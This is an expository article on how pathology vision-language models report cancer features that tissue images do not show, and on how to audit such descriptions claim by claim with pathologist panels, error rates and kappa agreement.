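# Vision-language models that report signs of cancer a tissue image does not show

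## Tissue slides, signs of malignancy and how a model describes them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. In pathology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, researchers use VLMs to describe microscope images, answer questions about them and draft diagnostic reports. The text is usually fluent and uses the correct vocabulary, but some of it describes signs of cancer that the tissue does not show.

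HistoGPT, a model that writes reports on skin biopsies, tended to diagnose a tumor in re-excisions from the Mayo Clinic that were free of tumor. Re-excisions are pieces of skin that surgeons cut from around an earlier tumor to check that none is left. In *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT*, Tran, Schmidle and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 15,129 scanned slides and had pathologists in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands grade its reports from 0 to 5. Reports on tumor-free re-excisions and inflammatory conditions together got one of the two lowest grades in 15 of 25 cases, while reports on basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, got the top grade in 24 of 25. Tran and colleagues think that more clinical context would help, and it might, but the image itself shows the absence of tumor cells.

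### From tissue to scanned image

Fresh tissue is soft and nearly colorless, so a laboratory has to prepare it before anyone can examine it under a microscope. Technicians fix the specimen in formalin to stop decay, embed it in paraffin wax, cut the block into sections a few micrometers thick and lay these on glass. They then stain the sections, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (HE). Hematoxylin colors nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colors the rest of the cell and the material between cells shades of pink. Processing also introduces defects, and *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* lists the common ones as folds, tears, holes, and areas with too much or too little stain.

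An HE slide shows shape, texture and essentially two colors. It does not label particular proteins or genes. Laboratories identify those with separate tests, such as immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies carry a colored marker to one chosen protein.

A scanner then turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image. At 20× magnification, one pixel covers about 0.5 micrometers, so a section 20 mm on each side becomes 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, or 1.6 billion. Lee, Oh and colleagues assembled 10,494 such images with matching reports for REG 2025, a report-writing competition (*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, 2026). The slides came from five institutions and three makes of scanner. The organizers excluded slides with poor focus or staining and cases that remained equivocal after expert review, which shrank the collection by 15.4%. Hospitals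 can't exclude such cases from routine work, so scores on a set like this one probably overstate somewhat how well the models would perform there.

### Signs of malignancy and what imitates them

Pathologists don't diagnose cancer from any single sign, because nearly every sign on the list has a benign lookalike. They combine what they see in individual cells with how the cells are arranged.

| Malignant feature | What it looks like on HE | Benign appearances that resemble it |
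|---|---|---|
| Nuclear enlargement and pleomorphism | Nuclei larger and often darker than normal, varying in size and shape from cell to cell | Cells healing an ulcer or reacting to inflammation; radiation damage |
| Prominent nucleoli | Conspicuous round dots inside the nucleus | Regenerating tissue; very active normal cells, such as liver cells |
| Mitoses (dividing cells), numerous or abnormal | Dark clumped chromosomes with no nuclear membrane, in a plate or two bands; abnormal ones may have three poles | Dying cells with shrunken dark nuclei; lymphocytes crushed during biopsy; ordinary division at the base of intestinal glands |
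| Necrosis | Pink, structureless dead tissue with nuclear debris | Tissue that lost its blood supply; infections such as tuberculosis; the site of an earlier biopsy |
| Loss of architecture | Crowded, fused or irregular glands, or sheets of cells with no glands | Normal glands cut at a slant; glands distorted by scarring |
| Invasion | Tumor cells beyond the boundary that normally contains them | Benign breast glands squeezed by scar tissue; gland tissue that a biopsy needle pushed out of place |

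Some signs of malignancy vary by organ. For colorectal cancer, *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) lists "dirty necrosis" (debris rich in white blood cells, filling the hollow of a gland), desmoplastic stroma (a fibrous reaction around infiltrating glands) and tumor budding (single cells or clusters of up to four at the invading edge).

Benign tissue is harder to describe than it seems, because much of a correct description states what is absent. *Adaptive Diagnostic Reasoning Framework for Pathology with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists some positive features for a normal sample, such as orderly tubules and glandular cells of uniform size, but also lists the lack of prominent nucleoli. *PathLang* (2026), a benchmark for pathology VLMs, describes a benign lymph node mostly by what is absent: isolated tumor cells, small deposits and large deposits.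 These negative claims must hold across the whole node, whereas "a metastasis is present" is true if there is one anywhere in it.

Models can misdescribe harmless imitators such as the hyperplastic polyp, a growth of the colon. Its glands have a sawtooth outline only near the surface, and its cells are not atypical. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedFoundationHub*, gave such a case to several small open models. None named the hallmark. Instead, they confidently described sawtoothing at the base of the glands or dysplasia, the precancerous change that defines a different kind of polyp. The case came from a teaching collection of questions and answers, so the errors may be due as much to faulty recall as to misreading the image.

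Some features indicate cancer only by degree. Mitoses occur in healthy tissue, and only their number or form counts as a sign of cancer. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, an overgrowth of abnormal cells in the ducts of the breast, has the same cell changes as ductal carcinoma in situ, which is cancer still confined to the ducts. The two differ in extent and severity. Lee and colleagues found that the competition's models commonly reported atypical ductal hyperplasia as ductal carcinoma in situ. Pathologists also disagree about borderline cases, so a reference judgment is less firm for these than for a normal lymph node, for example.

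Models' claims about nuclei deserve the most suspicion. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, required six general-purpose models to choose a reason for each verdict on breast tissue. When the models called benign images malignant, they mostly chose "nuclear features" as the reason.

### How a model turns a slide into text

A typical pathology VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. One example is ANTONI-α, which Moonemans, Ram and colleagues (2026) built and openly released in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots*. Software first finds the tissue and cuts it into patches. The encoder converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes its appearance, and a second network condenses all the slide's patch vectors into 513. The projector turns those into 256 vectors of the kind the language model normally receives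 for words. The language model works with these vectors and the user's question, without access to the pixels.

HistoGPT joins image and language differently, through extra layers inside the language model that draw on the image features at each step. In both designs the text comes out one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Moonemans and colleagues trained ANTONI-α to minimize

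$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x_{1:t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the reference answer, $T$ is the answer's length, and $x_{1:t-1}$ is everything before that token: the image vectors, the question and the answer so far.

This formula does not check any word against the tissue. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the word in that place in the reference answer. The model can achieve this by reading the image, but it can also learn that "marked nuclear pleomorphism" often follows "the tumor cells show", which requires no image. A model's language prior is what it can guess from wording and training text alone. The training texts add to the problem because, as Moonemans and colleagues point out, clinical reports often draw on several slides and special stains, while the model gets one HE slide, so it partly learns to describe tissue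 it never received.

Tran and colleagues also note that the first few words of a HistoGPT report roughly fix its outline. In one case, a benign mole that also had features of a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless warty growth), HistoGPT described the keratosis and missed the mole. When the team generated ten reports for the same slide, one had the correct diagnosis. Anyone testing a model that samples its words should therefore treat a single description as one of many the model could have produced.

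How much of a slide the model receives depends on the type of model. Patch-level models such as PathChat take a small region, up to about 1,024 pixels on a side, and Tran and colleagues estimate that such approaches can ignore up to 99% of the tissue. For PathChat's diagnostic test in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, a pathologist picked the regions by hand, so the result applies to cases where an expert has already found the right region.

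Slide-level models such as HistoGPT and ANTONI-α take in the whole section but compress it. At 20×, a 20 mm square of tissue holds about 32,000 patches of 224 × 224 pixels, which ANTONI-α reduces to 256 vectors for its language model. Other slide assistants usually use more, roughly 10,000 visual tokens per slide according to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*. ANTONI-α also computes its image features before the conversation starts, so it cannot re-examine the slide more closely when a user asks about mitoses.

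General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have no pathology encoder and cannot take a whole-slide image at full size, so users give them a shrunken overview (a thumbnail), a set of patches, or a tool for moving around the slide. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025) compared these inputs by asking GPT-5 to sort slides into 30 cancer types, where guessing scores about 3%. Balanced accuracy was 9.2% with a 1,024-pixel thumbnail, 15.5% with a vote over 30 random patches, and 32.3% when GPT-5 chose its own regions to enlarge. A specialist classifier that writes no text reached 88.8%, so the slides contained enough information to do much better. These classification scores are little direct evidence of whether a model's free descriptions are true, but a model that cannot tell the cancer types apart has a weak basis for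 describing their cells. A model can also take far more than 30 patches; *PolyPath* fed Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, up to 40,000 at 10× magnification.

A model that can move around a slide may still not look in the right place. In *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026) let ChatGPT 5.0 browse 35 veterinary slides in an online viewer and fill in 13 features for each. In many cases it filled in the features without ever inspecting the most relevant areas. A pathologist judged 336 of the 455 entries wrong, and 270 when the model was given the species and organ. Its answers tended to fit a tumor common in that animal and organ, regardless of what the slide contained.

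### What a thumbnail can and cannot show

Simple arithmetic settles whether a model could have seen a feature at all. If an image $N$ pixels wide covers a width $W$ of tissue, an object of diameter $d$ spans

$$p = \frac{dN}{W}$$

pixels. Moonemans and colleagues compared ANTONI-α with MedGemma, Google's open medical VLM, and gave MedGemma thumbnails 892 pixels wide. For a section 20 mm across, each pixel of such a thumbnail covers 20,000/892, or about 22 micrometers. A nucleus 10 micrometers wide spans 0.45 of a pixel. By area it fills about a sixth of one, and its color blends with whatever lies around it.

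| Image given to the model | Micrometers per pixel | Pixels across a 10-micrometer nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| 892-pixel thumbnail of a 20 mm section | 22.4 | 0.45 |
| 1,024-pixel thumbnail of the same section | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch at 10× | about 1 | 10 |
| Patch at 20× | about 0.5 | 20 |

The first row only approximates the scale in the actual experiment, because Moonemans and colleagues' software first packed the tissue together to remove blank background. This made the scale somewhat finer, but not nearly enough to close a gap of this size. A model given such a thumbnail cannot see chromatin, nucleoli or mitoses, but its description of them may still be true. The thumbnail shows the outline of a large irregular mass, and such masses often contain atypical nuclei, so the model can infer the nuclei and be right. A test that only counts correct statements cannot distinguish this inference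 from an observation.

In the published example, MedGemma's output repeatedly included the caveat that the model could not describe cell detail at that resolution. The model still diagnosed a benign lesion, but the slide showed a basal cell carcinoma.

The same formula shows that an 892-pixel image can cover an area at most 0.9 mm across if a nucleus is to span ten pixels, so a full 20 mm square needs about 500 such images. Chat services can shrink large uploads before they reach the model, so a tester should record the size of the image the model received as well as the size of the original file.

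### Visual hallucination and its neighbors

A visual hallucination is a statement that something is visible in the image when it is not. Much of the literature uses "hallucination" more loosely. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines it as output that is "clinically coherent but factually incorrect", and includes wrong measurements and omitted findings. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, also includes omissions but reports them separately from fabrications. In work on virtual staining, where software adds an artificial HE stain to an image of unstained tissue, the hallucination is in the generated image rather than in a statement about it. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

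*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) comes closer to the strict sense, listing visual hallucination as one of five error types. In its example, a model looking at a bleeding malformation of brain vessels reported cysts and the head of a tapeworm larva, neither of which was there, and diagnosed a parasitic infection. Buckley and colleagues' study found a milder problem in pathology. A pathologist who reviewed 28 of GPT-5's diagnostic traces found that the model repeatedly mentioned adnexal structures (such as hair follicles and sweat glands) that did not exist, and tended to overdiagnose skin cancers.

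Other kinds of error also make reports false, and HistoGPT has made most of them. It once misread red blood cells as eosinophils, a kind of white blood cell that stains bright pink, so it gave the wrong name to something that was present. In another case it correctly described the cells of one type of skin cancer but diagnosed a different type. It also made an error of omission when it overlooked a scabies mite. The last kind of error is a claim that no HE image could support, as when ANTONI-α reported visible staining for HER2, a receptor that guides breast cancer treatment. Other software can estimate HER2 status statistically from HE texture, but an HE image contains no HER2 stain.

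Hallucination can be hard to distinguish from misreading. Suppose a model reports a mitosis in benign tissue. If it mistook a dying cell for a dividing one, it misread a real object. If the image contains no dark nucleus of any kind, it hallucinated the finding. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a reviewer often cannot tell which happened unless the model gives a location. The difference hardly matters to the patient, but it matters for repairing the model, because a misreading points to the vision encoder and a hallucination points to the language prior.

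An overstated quantity counts as a sign the slide does not show only when the quantity itself is the sign of malignancy. In one prostate biopsy from the REG 2025 competition, tumor filled 5% of the tissue, but three models that had the diagnosis and grade right reported 15%, 50% and 90%. These are measurement errors, because the tumor was real. Reporting "Mitoses are frequent" when they are rare does count, because their frequency is the malignant feature.

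### Why a false malignant feature matters

*Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026) points out that one wrong word, "malignant" for "benign", has severe consequences in pathology. Treatment decisions rest on the report, and often nobody looks at the tissue again. Smaller errors can also do harm, even when the diagnosis is correct. Pathologists grade breast cancer by the Nottingham system, which scores tubule formation, nuclear pleomorphism and mitotic activity from 1 to 3 each. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. A tumor that scores 2, 2 and 1 is therefore grade 1. If a model reports mitoses that are not there and raises the last score to 3, the tumor becomes grade 2. One more false point for pleomorphism makes it grade 3, the group with the worst outlook. Lee and colleagues found that the models' scores for mitoses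 and tubules disagreed with the reference reports.

Errors also matter at surgical margins, the cut edges of a removed specimen, because tumor there usually leads doctors to consider a second operation. HistoGPT correctly identified 76% of margins with tumor but only 39% of those without it.

Omitting a real finding can also cause harm. For chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* notes that a fabricated collapsed lung could lead to a needless chest tube, and that an overlooked collection of fluid could delay its drainage. A model that never mentioned malignant features would never invent one, but it would be useless because it would also miss the real ones.

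Zhang and colleagues see one advantage in text, which is that a reader may be able to check a sentence and find it false, while nothing in a bare score shows when it is wrong. They also warn that readers can mistake a fluent rationale for evidence. The advantage is much smaller for a surgeon who has only the report than for a pathologist who has the slide on the screen.

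## Checking a description against pathologists, claim by claim

The most direct way to test a description is to have pathologists compare it with the tissue. To count invented signs of cancer, a tester has to split the description into claims, such as "mitoses are frequent", and have pathologists judge each one. A single grade for the whole description mixes truth with completeness and style, so an otherwise good description can get a high grade despite an invented mitosis.

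The pathologists need the slide for this, because existing reports leave too much out. For the REG 2025 reference reports prepared by Lee and colleagues, four trainees screened the reports, three board-certified pathologists reviewed them, and the team removed information that an image cannot show, such as the anatomical location. The resulting reports on benign tissue gave little more than the organ, the procedure and the type of lesion. If a model mentions mitoses in such a case, nobody can check the claim against the report. In *PathReportEval*, Singh and Knudsen (2026) compute their hallucination rate by comparing the generated report with the reference report, so a true observation that the pathologist didn't write down can count as hallucinated.

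### Splitting the text into claims

The sentence "The tumor shows marked nuclear pleomorphism, frequent atypical mitoses and focal necrosis" makes eight claims: a tumor is present, the nuclei vary in size and shape, the variation is marked, mitoses are present, they are frequent, some have abnormal forms, necrosis is present, and the necrosis is focal. If the tissue is normal bowel lining, where cells divide at the base of the glands, only the claim that mitoses are present is true.

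Presence and amount therefore need separate judgments. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that judges pathology texts. Under this prompt, the model must split the texts into individual claims, but it must also be generous and accept "mitotic figures" as a match for "high mitotic rate". That may be reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to interpret what a slide classifier has learned. In a test for false signs of malignancy, it would hide the difference between healthy bowel and a fast-growing tumor, since both contain mitotic figures.

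Some claims depend on others. If there are no mitoses, "frequent" and "atypical" are also false, but the model has made only one mistake. A tester can count claims about amount and form only where the feature itself is present. This would cut the seven errors above to four: the absent tumor, pleomorphism and necrosis, and the frequency or form of the mitoses, if the coder treats that as one error. Counting all seven is also defensible, but the two rules give very different error rates, so the tester should choose one before reading any output.

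Marking the exact words that are wrong also helps. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) covers descriptions of everyday images, but its annotation instructions transfer well to pathology. Annotators are told to mark the smallest piece of text that carries the error and to use a separate label for miscounting. In "10 to 15 mitoses per high-power field", a coder would mark only the number if the slide has mitoses but fewer of them.

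The tester should decide in advance which kinds of statement to list for checking. Negative statements such as "no necrosis" belong in the list, since a correct description of benign tissue consists largely of them. General knowledge ("these tumors often recur") does not, because it isn't about the image. The diagnosis should have its own line, apart from the features. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing detection methods generally don't check whether each clinical phrase is relevant to the visible evidence. A tester may well want to record relevance, but separately from truth, because an irrelevant remark can be true. Tran and colleagues describe a HistoGPT report that mentioned a bystander cyst next to a basal cell carcinoma. Mentioning the cyst was not a hallucination, even though it had no bearing on the diagnosis.

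### Four codes, with ANTONI-α as practice

Each claim then gets one of four codes:

- **Supported**: the image shows it.
- **Contradicted**: the image shows that it is false.
- **Not assessable on this image**: another HE image could settle it, but this one is too coarse or out of focus, or leaves out the relevant tissue.
- **Not visible on any HE image**: it would take a different stain, a genetic test or the patient's history.

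Moonemans and colleagues published examples of ANTONI-α's failures that make good practice material. They asked the model pointed questions about a single skin case, and its answers included the following claims.

| Claim in the answers | What there is to check it against | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mitoses are present | The case description mentions mitotic figures | Supported |
| There are about 10 to 15 mitoses per high-power field | The case description calls them "typical and rare" | Contradicted |
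| About 10% of the tissue is necrotic | Moonemans and colleagues write that necrosis was not prominent | Open until a reader has looked at the slide |
| HER2 staining is visible in the tumor cells | An HE slide carries no HER2 stain | Not visible on any HE image |
| Lymphocytes are present | The slide | Open until a reader has looked at the slide |
| Most of them are CD4+ T cells, with fewer CD8+ T cells | Only antibodies can separate these cells, which look alike on HE | Not visible on any HE image |

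The mitosis claim matters most here. A high-power field is the area a microscope shows at its usual high magnification, very roughly 0.2 mm², so 10 to 15 mitoses per field means about 50 to 75 per mm², which is too many to call rare. "Typical" in the case description refers to the shape of the mitoses, so a claim of atypical ones would also have been false.

ANTONI-α's output on HER2 included a "granular, dot-like pattern", language from antibody and gene tests. Such claims are false as observations, but a coder should keep them out of the "contradicted" column because they have a different cause (training reports that quote other tests). A pathologist will also spot them at once, while an inflated mitotic count is much harder to notice.

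ANTONI-α also correctly declined two questions. It answered that HE cannot show whether the gene KRAS has a mutation, and did not change its answer when the testers pressed it. It also declined to predict five-year survival. Both refusals still contain claims about the image. The KRAS answer describes the lesion as having features of a keratoacanthoma, a growth of squamous cells, while the survival answer describes it as a nevus, or mole, with some atypia and mitoses. A single lesion is unlikely to be both, so a coder who only marks these answers as "correct refusal" will miss at least one probable error.

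Moonemans and colleagues call this pattern a "positive compliance bias", meaning that when asked about a particular feature, the model tends to report that it is present and seldom that it is absent. The wording of the questions probably contributed, since asking how much necrosis there is suggests that there is some. One case and a handful of leading questions are not enough to estimate an error rate, and a model may report fewer nonexistent features when it writes an unprompted description.

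*PathMem* (2026) prints two models' descriptions of the same malignant tumor beside a reference text. One model gives 3 mitoses per mm² and the other gives 8, while the reference gives no count and notes only that cell division "can be observed at multiple points". At most one number is right, but a coder working from the text alone would have to pass both, so someone has to count the mitoses on the slide. The reference also puts the tumor at about 80% of the tissue, while both models put it at about 90%. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error.

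### From codes to rates

Suppose a model writes 40 descriptions with 12 claims each, 480 in all, and the readers find 400 claims supported, 24 contradicted, 36 not assessable on the image and 20 not visible on any HE image. At least four numbers could go into a paper as the "hallucination rate":

| What counts as a hallucination | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims, out of all claims | 24/480 | 5.0% |
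| Contradicted claims, out of those the image can settle | 24/424 | 5.7% |
| Contradicted claims and those no HE image could show | 44/480 | 9.2% |
| Everything the image does not support | 80/480 | 16.7% |

The 5.7% is the model's error rate on claims that could be checked against the image. The number of claims that were not assessable should appear beside it, because the error rate excludes them. Otherwise, a model that is given thumbnails and describes nuclei it cannot resolve would look better than it is.

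All of these are per-claim rates. Many studies report a per-description rate instead, meaning the share of descriptions with at least one false claim. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, for example, defines its hallucination rate as the proportion of cases with at least one hallucinated item. If each claim is false with probability $p$, and a description makes $n$ independent claims, the per-description rate is

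$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 12$, this gives $1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$. A model that gets 95% of its claims right would make at least one false claim in 46% of its 12-claim descriptions.

Claims in the same description are not independent. A model that makes a wrong diagnosis tends to also describe the features that belong to it, so false claims cluster. The share of descriptions containing a false claim could be anywhere from 5%, if all the false claims fell into a few entirely false descriptions, to 60%, if no description had more than one. The per-claim rate therefore only loosely constrains the per-description rate, and a tester should count both. Clustering also means that 480 claims about 40 slides carry less information than 480 independent observations, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole slides or patients.

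The length of the text also matters, because a longer description has more chances to include a false claim. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*, a report on a radiology study, GPT-5 hallucinated at least one finding in 60% of exams, against 46.8% for the older GPT-4V. If GPT-4V made 12 independent claims per exam, its figure corresponds to about 5.1% false claims. At the same rate, GPT-5 would reach about 60% by making 17 claims per exam. The per-exam rate therefore can't show whether GPT-5 was less accurate or only wordier. In pathology, dermatopathologists in Münster noted that HistoGPT's reports contained more observations than the human ones, so the same problem arises when comparing models with people.

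A surgeon who reads one report cares about the per-description rate, but the per-claim rate is fairer for comparing two models. An evaluation should also give both rates for malignant features alone, because a false "frequent mitoses" is more serious than a false "mild edema."

### What the readers see and know

A pathologist can use the whole slide at full magnification to decide whether a claim is true of the tissue, but needs the exact image the model received to decide whether the model could have seen what it claimed. The two judgments often differ. A model may correctly infer atypical nuclei from a thumbnail that doesn't show them, and "no mitoses" may be true of the patch the model received but false of the slide. Pathologists should look at the model's image before the slide, because they cannot forget the slide once they have seen it.

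Lucassen, van de Luijtgaarden and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Text Preprocessing for Multimodal Representation Learning*, ran one of the better-designed checks. For each of 50 skin lesions, a dermatopathologist read one report from each of two models and the report that a pathologist had written in routine practice. The reader saw the three reports in random order, did not know which was which, and had only the HE slides to check them against. Hiding the source keeps the reader from judging the models' reports more strictly, and including the human reports provides a baseline for judging how many errors the models make.

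A description can influence what the reader sees. Someone who has just read "atypical mitosis in the center of the field" may accept a smudged dark nucleus there as one. In *Illusion of competence* (Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues, 2026), a study of blood cells, the expert classified each cell before seeing the model's description of it. For tissue, readers could fill in a short checklist (mitoses, nuclear atypia, necrosis, invasion) before opening the description.

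In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had nine physicians check the explanations GPT-4V gave for its answers to a medical picture quiz, with the official answers and explanations in front of them. Having the official answers helps with unfamiliar cases, but a reader who knows the diagnosis expects its usual features and may accept a description of them without looking hard at the image.

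Jin and colleagues also noticed that physicians who did better on the quiz found flaws in a larger share of the explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.917 across the nine specialties. Nine points are few, and each physician judged different questions, so differences between the specialties may explain some of the correlation. Still, it suggests that less skilled readers miss errors, which makes the measured hallucination rate too low, and that a test on breast tissue needs readers who diagnose it.

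One reader is not enough, because nobody can separate the model's errors from the reader's. Two readers expose disagreement, and three can usually settle it by majority. For 50 descriptions of 12 claims each, three readers must make 1,800 judgments, which is laborious but feasible. It takes less work to have two readers judge every claim independently and bring in others only for disputes. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* used this approach for written cases. Four physicians in two separate groups compared the answers with the medical records, and two more decided the contested points.

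Pathologists will still disagree on some claims after discussing them. The two who marked answers for *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, the 2024 paper that introduced PathChat, discussed every disagreement and still could not fully agree on 25 of 260 questions. The paper leaves those questions out of its main accuracy figures but separately reports accuracy on the full set according to each pathologist. It is better to report disputed claims as a separate category, because dropping them tends to remove the borderline ones.

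Readers can also miss hallucinations if they check for them only in low-scoring texts. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, two radiologists rated the findings in each answer separately from the overall answer, without knowing which model had written it. They then sorted errors into types, including hallucination, but only for answers whose findings averaged 2.5 or less out of 5. The count therefore left out hallucinated lesions in otherwise good answers, which are the ones most likely to fool somebody.

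### How far pathologists agree

If two readers disagree about a claim, at least one of them is wrong, or the claim is too vague to have an answer. Before blaming a model for false claims, a tester has to know how often this happens. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two readers for what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. In an example with 100 claims, "unsupported" covers every claim that a reader did not mark as supported.

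| | Reader B: supported | Reader B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: supported** | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| **Reader A: unsupported** | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The readers agree on 85 claims, so $p_o = 0.85$. Chance agreement is $p_e = 0.68 \times 0.67 + 0.32 \times 0.33 = 0.561$. Kappa is therefore $(0.85 - 0.561)/(1 - 0.561)$, or about 0.66.

By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but the rate of unsupported claims still depends on how the two readers' judgments are combined. If a claim counts as unsupported only when both readers reject it, the rate is 25%. If one rejection is enough, it is 40%. Reader A alone would report 32% and Reader B 33%, although they rejected partly different claims. Two models that make unsupported claims equally often could therefore score 15 percentage points apart if they were tested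 under different rules.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for kappa when errors are rare. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists checked radiology reports for errors and, at one center, agreed on 97.93% of the reports. Mostly, they agreed that a report had no error. Their agreement on the reports with errors was 79.35%, and kappa was 0.783. These figures imply that both radiologists found an error in about 4% of reports and only one did in about 2%. A tester should expect the same pattern on benign tissue, where a decent model makes few false claims of malignancy, and should report agreement on the rejected claims separately.

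Kappa also varies with the feature, so one overall figure isn't much help for signs of malignancy. The two PathChat readers agreed on 92.6% of their judgments, with a kappa of 0.852, but those judgments included questions about treatment and further tests that can be answered without looking at the image. None of the audits of VLM descriptions in this section gives a kappa for mitoses or nuclear grade. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Model for Histopathologic Grading* cites a kappa of 0.56 among dermatopathologists and skin-cancer surgeons for the differentiation of squamous cell carcinoma of the skin, meaning how closely the tumor still resembles normal tissue. Like nuclear grade, differentiation is judged on a sliding scale, though the two are not the same.

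At a kappa of 0.56, two pathologists judging yes-or-no claims would agree on 78% of them and disagree on 22%, assuming both answers are equally common. Any single pathologist would therefore mark about 22% of claims wrong even if the model were as good as a pathologist, and a tester with only one reader would report all of those claims as hallucinations.

In the same paper, for example, a system built on Claude 4.5 Opus agreed closely with one reference dermatopathologist on the carcinomas (kappa 0.85), but hardly better than chance on how abnormal moles were (kappa 0.072). It graded 65.7% of the moles as moderately dysplastic, compared with 41.8% for the dermatopathologist. The system's tendency to choose the middle grade seems to be a real fault. With only one reference reader, there is no way to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is the system's error and how much is one person's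 reading of a notoriously subjective scale.

A claim about degree should count as false only when it lies outside the range of the panel's readings. If three pathologists count 1, 2 and 4 mitoses over the same ten high-power fields, a claim of 20 is false but a claim of 3 is not. ANTONI-α's figure would come to 100 to 150 over ten fields, which is outside any plausible range of disagreement between pathologists. For claims that a feature is present, such as "necrosis is present", a majority vote is usually enough. If the panel splits on whether a nucleus is dividing or dying, the claim counts as disputed.

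### Audits of pathology descriptions

Lucassen and colleagues compared two models, one trained on full pathology reports and the other only on the sentences that describe HE appearance. For each generated report, a reader counted the factual errors and the statements that the HE slides could neither confirm nor refute.

| Reports | Factual errors per report, all 50 cases | 25 common moles | 25 other lesions |
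|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on full reports | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Model trained on HE sentences only | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Pathologists, in routine practice | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The bottom row is the most useful result in the study. One experienced pathologist, looking at the same slides, found 0.7 factual errors per report in colleagues' work. Lucassen and colleagues attribute these to disagreement between observers, which seems right, though some may be simple mistakes. The models made 1.7 or 1.9 errors per report, about one more than the pathologists. Without the human reports for comparison, a reader would have attributed all of those errors to the models.

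The model trained on full reports also made an average of 3.0 unverifiable statements per report. The other made none, for reasons to do with its training, but the two models made nearly the same number of factual errors. A tester who combined unverifiable statements and factual errors into a single "hallucination" count would have seen a large improvement and missed that the models were about equally wrong about the cells.

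The study had only one reader. It counted the errors in each report but not the total number of claims, so it gives no per-claim error rate. It also didn't record which errors were invented signs of malignancy.

Aubreville and colleagues' test of ChatGPT 5.0 on veterinary slides is newer and scores individual features. One of its 13 entries, "malignancy criteria", covered nuclear pleomorphism and mitotic activity. The model got this entry right on 12 of the 35 slides when given only the image, and on 16 when also given the animal and the organ. It got the entry for nucleoli right on 12 slides either way. For invasion, the number rose from 7 to 18, although the slides were the same. The extra information may have helped the model examine the right parts of the image, or just guess from what such tumors usually do.

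These are the most specific published figures on malignant features in free descriptions, and they are bad. But they don't measure how often the model reports features that aren't there. A wrong entry could mean that the model reported absent mitoses, missed real ones or misjudged their number, and the single rater did not separate these errors. All 35 slides showed tumors or tumor-like growths, so there was little chance to catch a model reporting cancer in healthy tissue.

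Descriptions can look much more accurate when they are rated as a whole. For *Beyond Pixel Simulation* (2025), a pathologist rated 500 image descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and reviewed by GPT-5. The pathologist called 43.4% excellent, 50.2% acceptable and 6.4% unusable. "Acceptable" excluded factual errors, so by these ratings at most 6.4% of the descriptions contained one. If each description made 12 independent claims, that rate would mean about one false claim in 180. GPT-5's review may have removed many errors beforehand, so the descriptions are not comparable with raw model output. A pathologist grading a whole paragraph from 1 to 3 can also easily miss one wrong clause. A second reader checking a sample claim by claim would have shown how often that happened.

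The 2024 PathChat comparison was stricter about errors. A pathologist wrote five questions for each of 52 cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumors, and four models answered all 260. Seven pathologists ranked the answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred PathChat to GPT-4V on 56.5% of questions (the median of the seven) and GPT-4V to PathChat on 22.3%. They ranked answers by how well they followed the prompt, then by completeness, succinctness and proper terminology. These rankings don't measure hallucination, and a false detail can even make an answer look more complete.

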